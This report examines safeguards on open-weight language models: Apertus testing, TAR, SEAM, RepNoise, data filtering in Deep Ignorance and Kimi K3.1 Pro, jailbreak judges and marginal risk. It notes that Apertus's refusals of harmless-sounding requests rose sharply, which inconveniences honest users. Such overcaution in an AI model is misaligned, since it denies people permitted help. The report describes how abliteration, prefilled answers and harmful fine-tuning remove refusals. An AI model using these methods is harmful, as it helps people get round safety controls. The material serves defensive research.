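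Apertus is a family of models from Swiss public institutions, led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. The institutions publish the training data and methods as well as the weights. Version 1.5, from October 2026, comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and even the larger is small by current standards. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) assume that later training can remove refusals, so they assess a model's usefulness for harm separately from its willingness to help.

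Their refusal tests alone would not have supported a release. The 8B model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests from HarmBench, but with 31.5% when testers used human-written jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited ability.

The refusals also inconvenience ordinary users. On a set of requests that sound harmful but mostly are not, the 8B model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after its first round of instruction training to 81.5% in the released version. For the 70B model, it rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of those requests do deserve a refusal, so the trend is more reliable than the totals. The extra refusals affect honest users more than attackers, who can edit them out of the model.

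Before release, the team made abliterated copies of every candidate model and questioned them by hand alongside the originals. The team did this in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. A single risk that was both likely and severe could have stopped the release.

Three outside organisations had early access. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested for help with cyberattacks. Spiez Laboratory, a government centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, had access for testing in those fields. The defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed overall risk. The team also gave external evaluators the abliterated versions to save them time getting past refusals.

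The edited models produced realistic-looking instructions for chemical and other weapons. None that the team examined was complete enough for someone to build the weapon at home or went beyond what was already on the web. The models gave no useful help with specialised military knowledge. Orange Cyberdefense found that they were of limited use for cyberattacks, and much less useful than other common open models. They could not follow formats reliably enough to automate an attack. The team approved the release.

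These findings are narrower than OpenAI's because the team reports no attempt to train the models to be more capable of harm. Its main weapons scenario was an amateur working at home. It excluded biological and nuclear weapons because an amateur would lack the equipment and materials, and it considered tests for these weapons more important for leading models. That is reasonable for a model of this size, but the tests don't show what a well-equipped group could do with the model after further training.

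Readers also have to take much of the evaluation on trust. Xu and colleagues withhold their test criteria because these could help attackers, though they offer the internal review on request. They attribute the cyber findings to Orange Cyberdefense but report no separate verdict from Spiez Laboratory. Still, they name the evaluators, so readers know whom to ask, and testing edited copies makes the result much more relevant to attackers than a refusal rate.

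Any developer able to train a model can also afford the Swiss team's test, because editing out refusals costs very little. Expert evaluators cost more, but a developer needs them for any serious assessment of dangerous knowledge.

### What model cards disclose

A model card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, limits and risks. In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reviewed model cards and technical reports from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and found no sign that any of the three companies had tested a model after removing its safeguards.

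| Release | Published safety testing | Tests without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama models | Meta says it assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gives no methods or results | None reported |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Short test of compliance with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy | None reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Refusal tests and dangerous-capability tests | Yes, with further training for harm |
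| Apertus 1.5 | Refusal tests and review by hand | Yes, with outside evaluators |

The first three rows describe what was public in 2025. Developers may have run tests they never published, but users and governments cannot rely on results they have not seen. Worst-case testing was still uncommon in mid-2026, and researchers had not agreed on how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

A larger survey shows that the ordinary model card helps little. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 75.2% of the cards included safety-specific content. The team searched for keywords, so a one-line disclaimer could count. In many safety sections, developers say only that the model may produce harmful content,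 without explaining how they tested it or which attacks defeated its safeguards.

Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a model card disclosed, whereas the developer's identity mattered a great deal. Cards from Meta and Google mentioned safety topics more often than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. However, the table suggests that frequent mentions of safety don't mean a developer has tested for tampering. Many models fall outside the legal requirements, because the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models require safety disclosures mainly for models trained with very large amounts of computing.

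Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for open models. Developers would use it to list the earlier models a new one derives from, describe how they trained its safety behaviour, and report how well that behaviour held up in realistic tests. Many developers train on another model's outputs, and without a record of those earlier models, a company adapting the result cannot tell where its refusals came from or how well anyone tested them.

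They also want standard rules on acceptable use, which only 21.2% of the 500 models had, and licences that make those rules binding. At least 61.4% of the models came with permissive licences, most of them written for ordinary software. These licences grant such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses may have no legal force. Better licences could influence companies that host or sell altered models, because those companies risk losses in court, but would do little about an anonymous user with a downloaded copy.

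## Safeguards built to survive tampering

A developer that finds an altered copy of its model dangerous can withhold the weights or try to build a model that is less useful to an attacker even after alteration. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. Researchers have pursued it in two main ways. Some train the finished model further so that harmful fine-tuning either fails or ruins the model. Others leave dangerous material out of the training data so that removing the model's refusals exposes less dangerous knowledge.

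### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues proposed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in 2024. During training, a program repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful material and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy comes out less harmful. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

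(average harm of attack(θ) over the simulated attacks) + λ × (loss of ordinary ability)

Ordinary refusal training reduces the harm of a model with weights θ, whereas TAR reduces the harm of the models an attacker could produce by changing θ. λ sets how much weight training gives to the model's ordinary abilities relative to reducing that harm.

TAR's main version is meant to remove knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, not just to teach refusals. According to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks, most of them fine-tuning runs with different settings, and reported that it could resist up to 5,000 training steps.

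SEAM, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. It relies on gradients. The gradient of a model's error on some task is the direction in which a small change to the weights increases that error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM pushes the gradient for harmful answers and the gradient for ordinary answers to point in opposing directions. If an attacker then takes a small step of size η to improve the harmful answers, the error on ordinary tasks changes by about

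−η × (g_harmful · g_ordinary)

where g stands for each gradient. If g_harmful is (1, 0), g_ordinary is (−0.8, 0.6) and η is 0.1, the ordinary error rises by 0.08. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe the claim, any attempt to train the model for harm inevitably makes it worse at everything else. The formula holds only for small steps from the released weights, though. Gradients change as training goes on, so the two may stop opposing each other during a long attack.

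An older method, RepNoise, pushes a model's internal activations for harmful requests towards random noise. Its developers, Rosati and colleagues, reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Ten examples were enough to make the ordinary version fail to refuse half of all test requests.

### Repeating the tests with small changes

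Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google tested the claims for RepNoise and TAR on the protected models that the developers had published. They mostly used attacks that the developers said their safeguards could withstand.

For RepNoise, they used the original code, data, settings and judge. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples, which the original code had always presented in the same order. They ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most harmful result of the five was almost as harmful as Llama 2-7B-Chat's without the safeguard. Without the shuffling, they reproduced the published result. The original figures were therefore accurate, but they came from a single run, and fine-tuning a small model costs so little that few attackers would give up after one failure.

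TAR also failed in some runs when the team repeated three of the original attacks with different random orderings. The team found that a safeguard could also look much weaker if they used different software for the same training, changed the settings slightly, or made a small change to the template around the test questions. The template result is a particular problem for methods meant to remove knowledge, because a model that no longer knows something shouldn't recover it when a tester formats the question differently. Qi and colleagues say that "unlearning" methods often leave the information in the model, where it is easy to recover. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effects of such methods.

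### Attacks that involve no fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues attacked the safeguards by fine-tuning, the kind of attack the developers had prepared for. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tried abliteration and prefilling instead. They applied TAR and SEAM to Llama 3.1 8B and measured how often the protected models gave harmful answers to requests from three lists, including BeaverTails.

| Test set | Safeguard | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
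|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None added | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None added | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

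The conference abstract of *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that compliance rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, though the full paper gives 96% as the top of the range. The 16% comes from a TAR-protected model with only 1 billion parameters. The "under 10%" figure doesn't hold in every case, since the TAR model complied with 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack.

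SEAM gave hardly any protection against abliteration. TAR did better, but how much better is unclear because the paper reports two sets of figures for what should be the same attack. The table above has 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, while a later comparison in the paper has 68% and 77%.

The scoring also favours the attacker. Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted the attack on a request as successful if any version answered it. This matters little for SEAM, where ten versions, chosen in advance on separate requests, got answers to between 70% and 96% of the requests on each list. It matters more for TAR, where the single version that had looked best in advance answered only 6% of the BeaverTails requests, 30% of those from AdvBench and 40% of those from HarmBench. Someone who downloaded one edited copy of a TAR model would therefore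 get answers to far fewer requests than the headline range suggests.

These results are also an incomplete test of TAR because Kuo and colleagues trained their own copies to refuse harmful requests, a use for which TAR's developers had claimed only marginal success. The study doesn't test the version that removes weapons knowledge. The low prefill scores probably overstate how well both safeguards resist prefill attacks, because the team used one generic opening for every request. The prefill study by Struppek and colleagues found such openings far less effective than more specific ones.

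### Why stopping one attack need not stop another

TAR trains a model to resist only the changes it simulates, all of which are fine-tuning runs. The resulting weights may be hard to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. Abliteration instead produces that behaviour by subtracting one component from the model's matrices, and nothing in TAR's objective makes this subtraction harder.

SEAM's penalty takes effect only when someone trains the model on harmful answers. An attacker who edits out the refusal direction does no training, and one who writes a prefill doesn't change the weights. In both cases the model keeps its general ability and any harmful knowledge from pretraining. Kuo and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that the safeguards are designed for attackers who need to teach the model something harmful, when usually attackers only need to get it to use harmful knowledge it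 already has.

Kuo and colleagues tried adding abliteration to the simulated attacks, which lowered the success of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by 10% to 20%. SEAM-protected models remain highly vulnerable even so, and models can have several independent refusal directions for an attacker to try. The safeguards also generally made models worse at following everyday instructions.

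### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data avoids this race between particular attacks and particular defences, because editing a model's refusals cannot make it produce information it never learned. The largest open experiment on this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design but differed in whether their training data included text related to biological threats.

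The team used a language model to list specialist terms from about 24,000 biology documents. Its strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. For the last stage of training only, the team used a less strict version that sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored roughly half of them. Most documents didn't need this second check, so the whole process took less than 1% of the computation used in training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which would cost $5,760 at $2 per GPU-hour.

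To measure dangerous knowledge, the team used the biology questions from WMDP, the set of harmless stand-in questions that FAR.AI uses to measure its safety gap. They trained the unfiltered model until it answered about 50% correctly. Guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the team made two stricter tests. One kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answers alone. In the other, the model had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives.

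On the test without answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the 868 questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects. The team saw no loss of ability in the filtered models on unrelated subjects, common sense or reading.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific text of the kind the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards had all failed within several hundred steps, often much sooner. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking but made no difference to the filtered models. A company could adapt such a model to its own documents without accidentally restoring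 the dangerous knowledge.

The attack was large for an academic test but not for a serious attacker. Each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost about $68 at $2 per GPU-hour. Finding the right text is harder than getting the computing, and the researchers already had a suitable collection. An attacker with more money, data and patience could use far more than 300 million tokens, and the experiment doesn't show how many it would take to overcome the model's resistance.

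The models were also weak by the standards of 2025, and the team didn't train them to hold conversations. A much larger model could quite possibly work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. OpenAI's cuts to the biology data for gpt-oss made no clear difference to its scores, though halving the data on a subject is much milder than removing it all.

### What a user can put back

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An attacker can therefore supply some of the missing knowledge by pasting in documents or connecting the model to a search engine.

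Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths. It often kept models from using an answer contained in the abstract, but fine-tuning removed this protection. A model with both safeguards did better across the range of attacks than a model with only one. Nothing the team tried resisted an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then gave it the documents.

How much this matters depends on the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a paper through a search tool can also read it without the model's help, so the model adds only a little. I expect that argument to hold better for a trained biologist than for a novice, who may need the model to explain the paper or connect it with others. Filtering protects best when no one has written the knowledge down in an accessible place, because then neither the model nor the attacker has a document to read.

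The team also tried teaching models false information about dangerous biology, but this didn't work. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

### Moonshot's data removal

Moonshot AI used data removal in a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, out of concern about hacking rather than biology. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from the data for mid-training, a late stage of general training, and from the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. It kept the general coding tasks.

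Moonshot then used its own test of exploiting real software flaws to compare the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The table combines figures from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, with one from ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
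| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |

All these figures come from Moonshot, and nobody outside the company has verified them. An outsider would need the internal test and the unreleased version, as well as the public weights, to repeat the comparison.

If the figures are taken at face value, the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the model anyone can now download is still far better at this work than the one it replaces.

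Moonshot can reasonably reply that it never promised a harmless model. According to The Indian Express, its aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the frontier of cyber ability. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. K3.1 Pro also trails the leading closed models on two other exploit tests in ITHome's table, with 74.7 against 83 to 100 on one and 20.7 against 30.4 to 42.4 on the other. But such an aim gets easier to meet every time a competitor releases a stronger model. It also restricts only what one company releases, so attackers may still be able to download more capable models from others.

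The data cuts do have one clear advantage over the model's refusals. FAR.AI bypassed the refusals with a few lines of prefilled text, but prefilled text can't supply skills the model never learned.

### Why biology is easier to filter than coding

Moonshot's cuts were less thorough than those in the biology experiment. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the company did not retrain from scratch on a clean dataset. The new model presumably retains whatever K3 had learned about hacking, which could explain some of the difference in results.

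The subjects also differ in how easily dangerous knowledge can be removed. Dangerous biology depends heavily on specialist facts, and the documents that contain them use specialist words. Developers can find most of these documents with a list of terms and leave them out of training without making the model worse at history or common sense. Hacking also requires specialist facts, but much of the work consists of reading code, spotting mistakes, running programs and trying again, which a model learns from ordinary programming. A developer who removed those skills would no longer have a coding model to sell, and the November 2025 safety update gives coding as its example of a skill that is valuable to customers and useful to attackers.

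Moonshot's numbers fit this explanation. Even with the security material removed, the score rose by almost 48 points over K3, most likely because of better general coding, though some security material may have remained. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of the announcement, adds that the model receives the program's source code and a short hint in each task. If that is right, the model starts with much of the relevant information, and its success depends mostly on skill.

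Bengio, Clare and colleagues draw a related distinction, saying that filtering may do more to prevent complex behaviour, such as help with weapons, than simple behaviour, such as writing offensive text. A model needs only ordinary language to be offensive. Exploit development is complex, so by that reasoning filtering should work on it, but it also relies on skills that developers want models to keep. I suspect this reliance matters more than the complexity.

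### Whether a higher cost is worth having

None of these safeguards is permanent, and their developers mostly don't claim otherwise. The case for them is that they make an attack take more work. Qi and colleagues criticize the methods they broke but accept that these may still make attacks harder in some cases. They compare the problem to rating a safe. A safe with a TL-15 rating can hold off an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't mean the safe is unbreakable, but buyers find it useful because it specifies the tools and the time. A developer could similarly state that a model resists a given number of fine-tuning steps on a given kind of data, and that it has not been tested against other attacks.

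The comparison also shows where the argument is weakest. A fifteen-minute delay is worth paying for because a guard or the police may arrive, but nobody will interrupt a person working on a downloaded model. Most attackers don't even have to do the work, since they can download a copy that someone else has altered. The relevant cost is therefore the one facing the first capable person who is willing to share, and raising it from $2 to $200 would make almost no difference.

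Filtering training data seems more likely to make tampering meaningfully harder. Someone restoring the missing knowledge needs suitable documents, enough expertise to recognise them and a way to check that the model has learned the right thing. Fewer people can do this than can run an abliteration tool, although they too could share what they make. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus, call careful filtering of training data the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release.

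The same statement warns against relying on prevention alone once weights are public. It recommends measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and patching software flaws faster. A safeguard that holds for six months is useful mainly if people spend that time fixing the software that a less restricted model would help someone attack.

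## Whether earlier results predict the next release

Few safeguards built into a model's weights have lasted, so it is tempting to write off the next model's refusals before anyone has tested them. CBS News quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calling the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". Toh and Jain rely on five studies of models from 2023 or earlier when they argue about the frontier models of 2026. Claims like these rest on an argument that people seldom write out in full:

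1. Earlier open models lost their refusals cheaply.
2. The cause is general. Refusals are a thin addition to knowledge that the model keeps, and the attacker has the weights.
3. The new model shares that cause.
4. So the new model will lose its refusals cheaply too.

The prediction rests on claims about the cause as well as on results from old models. A developer that says its latest model is different therefore has to explain which part of the cause it has changed, which it would not have to do if the prediction were only an extrapolation.

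### Failures that nobody publishes

People who fail to break a model may be less likely to publish than those who succeed, so the published record could make open models look weaker than they are. Nobody knows how many failed attempts are missing from it.

How much this bias matters depends on what the record is used to show. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teaming often serves as an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure can happen. One verified success is enough to show that a particular model can lose its refusals, however many failed attempts went unreported. The bias can distort success rates, times and prices more. If ten teams attack a model and only the fastest publishes, readers see the shortest time and may take it for the typical one. But later attackers can copy the method that worked, so the shortest time may be the one that matters to them.

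Studies that cover many models and report every result are less prone to selective reporting, and FAR.AI's prefill study did this for 50 models. Some failed attacks have also been published. Automatically optimised suffixes did no better than plain requests on Llama 3.1 8B, and the best of 30 public jailbreaks achieved little against GLM-5.2. But prefills and fine-tuning easily overcame Llama 3.1 8B's refusals, and CAISI did not try changing GLM-5.2's weights. Neither failure shows that a model's refusals would hold up against someone who has the weights and can choose the method.

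Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version". That is probably a little too strong, since Young found published versions without refusals for nine of the ten models in his study.

### Whether the cause is general

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights, so that part of the claim about the cause is true by definition. The other part, that refusals are a thin addition to knowledge the model retains, depends on how developers train models today, which they could change.

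Developers could try to train refusals that are harder to remove. Attempts such as TAR and SEAM have done better against the attacks they were built for than against others. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list what such a safeguard would have to withstand in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, including fine-tuning, direct edits, pruning, compression and merging with other models. They say that current safeguards typically fail across this range. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models and has no obvious interest in exaggerating how easily people can remove their safeguards.

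Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is a more serious objection because the argument depends on the model having learned that material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also reduce some useful abilities. A filtered model's refusals may be as easy to remove as any other model's. The prediction that they will be removed could then be correct but matter much less, because the model would have learned less about dangerous subjects.

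Filtering training data helps only with the subjects a developer has filtered, and only as far as the filter worked. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers have not established which training texts produce which abilities. For example, Moonshot reduced the cyber material in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but most of the model's hacking ability remained.

### Whether the new model shares the cause

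The 2026 releases from DeepSeek and Moonshot look much like earlier models in this respect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly every plain request but complied almost every time an attacker wrote the start of the answer, as expected if their refusals still depended mainly on how the answer begins.

Models differ in which attacks they resist. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resisted most prefills until the attacker skipped its reasoning, and Qwen3.8 and Olmo 3.1 each held up fairly well against one kind of edit but not another. These differences are a good reason to doubt that a given method will work on the next model, but a weaker reason to doubt that at least one method will. If three methods each failed on half of all new models, and their failures were unrelated, all three would fail on only one model in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The true share could be higher because the failures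 are probably related to some degree, since a developer that prepares for one attack may prepare for others.

Size raises a different difficulty, which concerns the word "cheaply". Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. They distinguish four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools
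- skilled developers with a single machine
- professional teams that can fine-tune and edit models fully
- attackers with money, data and computing comparable to a developer's

Under this framework, though, the groups can't be considered separately, because once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and published the modified version, ordinary users pay only to run it.

### Why success rates carry over badly

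Even if the next model does lose its refusals, the attack success rates from earlier studies are poor forecasts of its own rate. Researchers often compare rates that measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to judging two medical treatments by comparing the two-year survival rate under one with the three-year rate under the other. A fair comparison requires both rates to measure the same thing accurately.

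Poorly chosen test requests can make earlier results a poor guide to a new release. An earlier study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and the models it tested complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first try, with no jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and found that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Answering the two allowed requests is not a safety failure, but those answers still count toward the success rate.

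Automatic judges add errors of their own. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared several judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. The error in the overall rate follows from these two figures:

reported rate = true rate × (share of harmful answers caught / share of flagged answers that are harmful)

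On these answers, the classifier would overstate the success rate by about 17% (0.974 / 0.835 ≈ 1.17), and the weakest chat model would understate it by more than 90%. If an old study used the classifier as its judge and a new one used the chat model, a reader could conclude that developers had almost solved the problem, even though both judges had graded the same answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even more discouraging results. It tested four judges on answers from four open models under several attacks, and on average they were only slightly more accurate than chance. However, the sample was unusually hard. To save labour, people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had marked as harmful, which excluded the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore suggests that judges can be unreliable on borderline and garbled answers, but it does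 not show how often they err overall.

The paper shows that a count of flagged answers can be misleading. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers, or 22%, as harmful. The paper's text gives the harmful share as 78%, but the counts and its description of the scores both fit 22%. Attacks that make many attempts are especially prone to producing answers that are wrongly flagged as harmful, and one of those tested made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

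Comparing the same model before and after an attack, with the same requests and the same number of tries, avoids much of this problem. An attack can still change a model's style, and so change how often the judge is wrong, but judge error is unlikely to explain a fall in refusals as large as the one Lermen and colleagues reported for Llama 2. A ten-point difference between two models in different studies, however, may not reflect a real difference between the models.

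### When an old result is enough

Whether earlier work can stand in for a test depends on the claim.

| Claim about an untested open model | Do earlier results support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with the weights can probably remove its refusals | Yes, if the developer trained them in the usual way | Many methods have worked on many models, including recent ones |
| Its low rate of harmful answers makes it safe to publish | No, and they are enough to reject the inference | The rate describes only the unaltered model |
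| A particular attack will work on it | No | Models differ in which attacks they resist |
| It will comply with 99% of harmful requests | No | The figure depends on the requests, tries and judge |
| Removing its refusals will cost a few dollars | Only for a model of similar size and design | Computing, labour and data all vary |
| It will give serious help with weapons or hacking | No | This depends on what the model can do, which removing refusals does not settle |

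Tse and colleagues advise developers to test again after any material change in the training data, post-training, architecture, tool use or release method. Outsiders can use the same list to judge how well an old result applies to a new release. If testers have already removed a model's refusals, a lightly updated version will very likely lose them too. A model trained from scratch on filtered data needs new tests, at least of what it can do once its refusals are removed.

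Until someone has run those tests, it is sensible for a developer to assume that the refusals will fail. Unnecessary precautions would take some time, but the developer can't recall the weights once it has released them.

### What a model can still do after a jailbreak

A model without refusals is dangerous only if it can do something harmful, keeps that ability through the attack, and provides help that the attacker could not easily get elsewhere.

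Researchers can measure the loss of ability without asking about weapons. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made Llama 3.1 models refuse questions on mathematics and biology, which have known answers, and then attacked those refusals in eight ways. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that the model loses:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

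The accuracy figures include only the questions that the model answered, so refusals do not count as mistakes. The 70-billion-parameter model originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. One attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced that accuracy by up to 91%, which would leave the model solving about 8%. Fine-tuning and filling the prompt with examples of compliance both largely preserved the model's ability, although the second method often failed to get an answer.

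A jailbreak's success rate did not predict how much it reduced the model's accuracy, so a high success rate is no evidence that the answers are correct. Nikolić and colleagues had added most of the refusals they tested themselves, and a company's safety training might behave differently, so they also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own refusals by rewording mathematics problems to be about bombs and similar subjects. Accuracy fell by up to 26%.

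The larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy when jailbroken as the smaller ones. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Anthropic's stronger models lost less than its weaker ones. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, whereas the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

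The choice of jailbreaks probably explains part of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 encode the question in a cipher, which the weaker Claude models often couldn't decode. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would. Their study covers only closed models from one company, which did the testing itself, but it is a good reason not to assume that a jailbreak will make a strong model less capable.

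Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on difficult science questions and 12.0% on a biology test that relies mostly on recall. In a preliminary trial on a task with many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by 40% on average. A jailbroken model may therefore be better at reciting facts than at carrying out a long project.

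People who have the weights seldom need ciphers, because there is no outside filter to get past. They can use fine-tuning, which reduced ability only slightly in the Llama experiments, or abliteration, which has lowered reasoning models' scores on hard tests by more. Both methods are likely to leave most of the model's ability intact. Multiple-choice questions can't show whether that ability would be useful to a criminal.

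### Marginal risk

An altered model adds little danger if it only repeats what a search engine or an older model already provides. Marginal risk is the name for the part that the release itself adds:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

In a 2024 report, summarised by Toh and Jain, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor these models and act as they improved. The NTIA based its conclusion on the models and evidence available in 2024, so it doesn't show whether restrictions would be justified for a model released in late 2026.

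In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness against existing alternatives, including closed models and other technologies. This approach has held up better than the verdict based on it. Few evaluations make the comparison systematically, though OpenAI's study of gpt-oss did so for biology. Casper and colleagues still describe the added risk of open models in general, compared with closed models, as unclear.

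Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. This makes sense if an attacker can use the closed model for the same purpose, but some closed models are hard to jailbreak, and their developers can ban anyone they catch. An open model that trails them by a year may still be the most capable one that a criminal can use unobserved. In that case, the relevant comparison is between the new model and the best open model already available, plus whatever help the criminal could get from a closed model despite its safeguards.

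The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk add up, so comparing each release only with the one before can also miss a large total increase. If each of ten releases raises some risk by 5% over the previous level, the total risk rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as the single release.

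Risk also depends on how well potential targets can defend themselves. A model that can write exploits is less dangerous when software companies fix flaws quickly, and open models can help them do that. Tse and colleagues say the net effect depends on whether these defences spread faster than the models improve and reach attackers.

### What different parties conclude

After removing Llama 2's refusals in 2023, Lermen and colleagues urged Meta to reconsider publishing the weights of its powerful models. Their best reason was that publication is permanent, so a developer gets only one chance to prepare a model for every attack that anyone later invents. They accepted that open weights had important benefits, including for safety research, but thought the harms of future releases would outweigh them. Later experiments have largely borne out their prediction about refusals but have not settled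 the one about harm, which requires evidence of what people do with altered models and what they could have done without them.

The more than 70 companies that signed the July 2026 letter, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, accept that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose banning them. According to CBS News, they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in is a good example. The signatories also write that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei replied that, for developing safeguards, the opposite seemed "at least as likely" to him. Both sides have money at stake, since several signatories publish open models or sell the hardware that runs them, and Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells access to closed ones.

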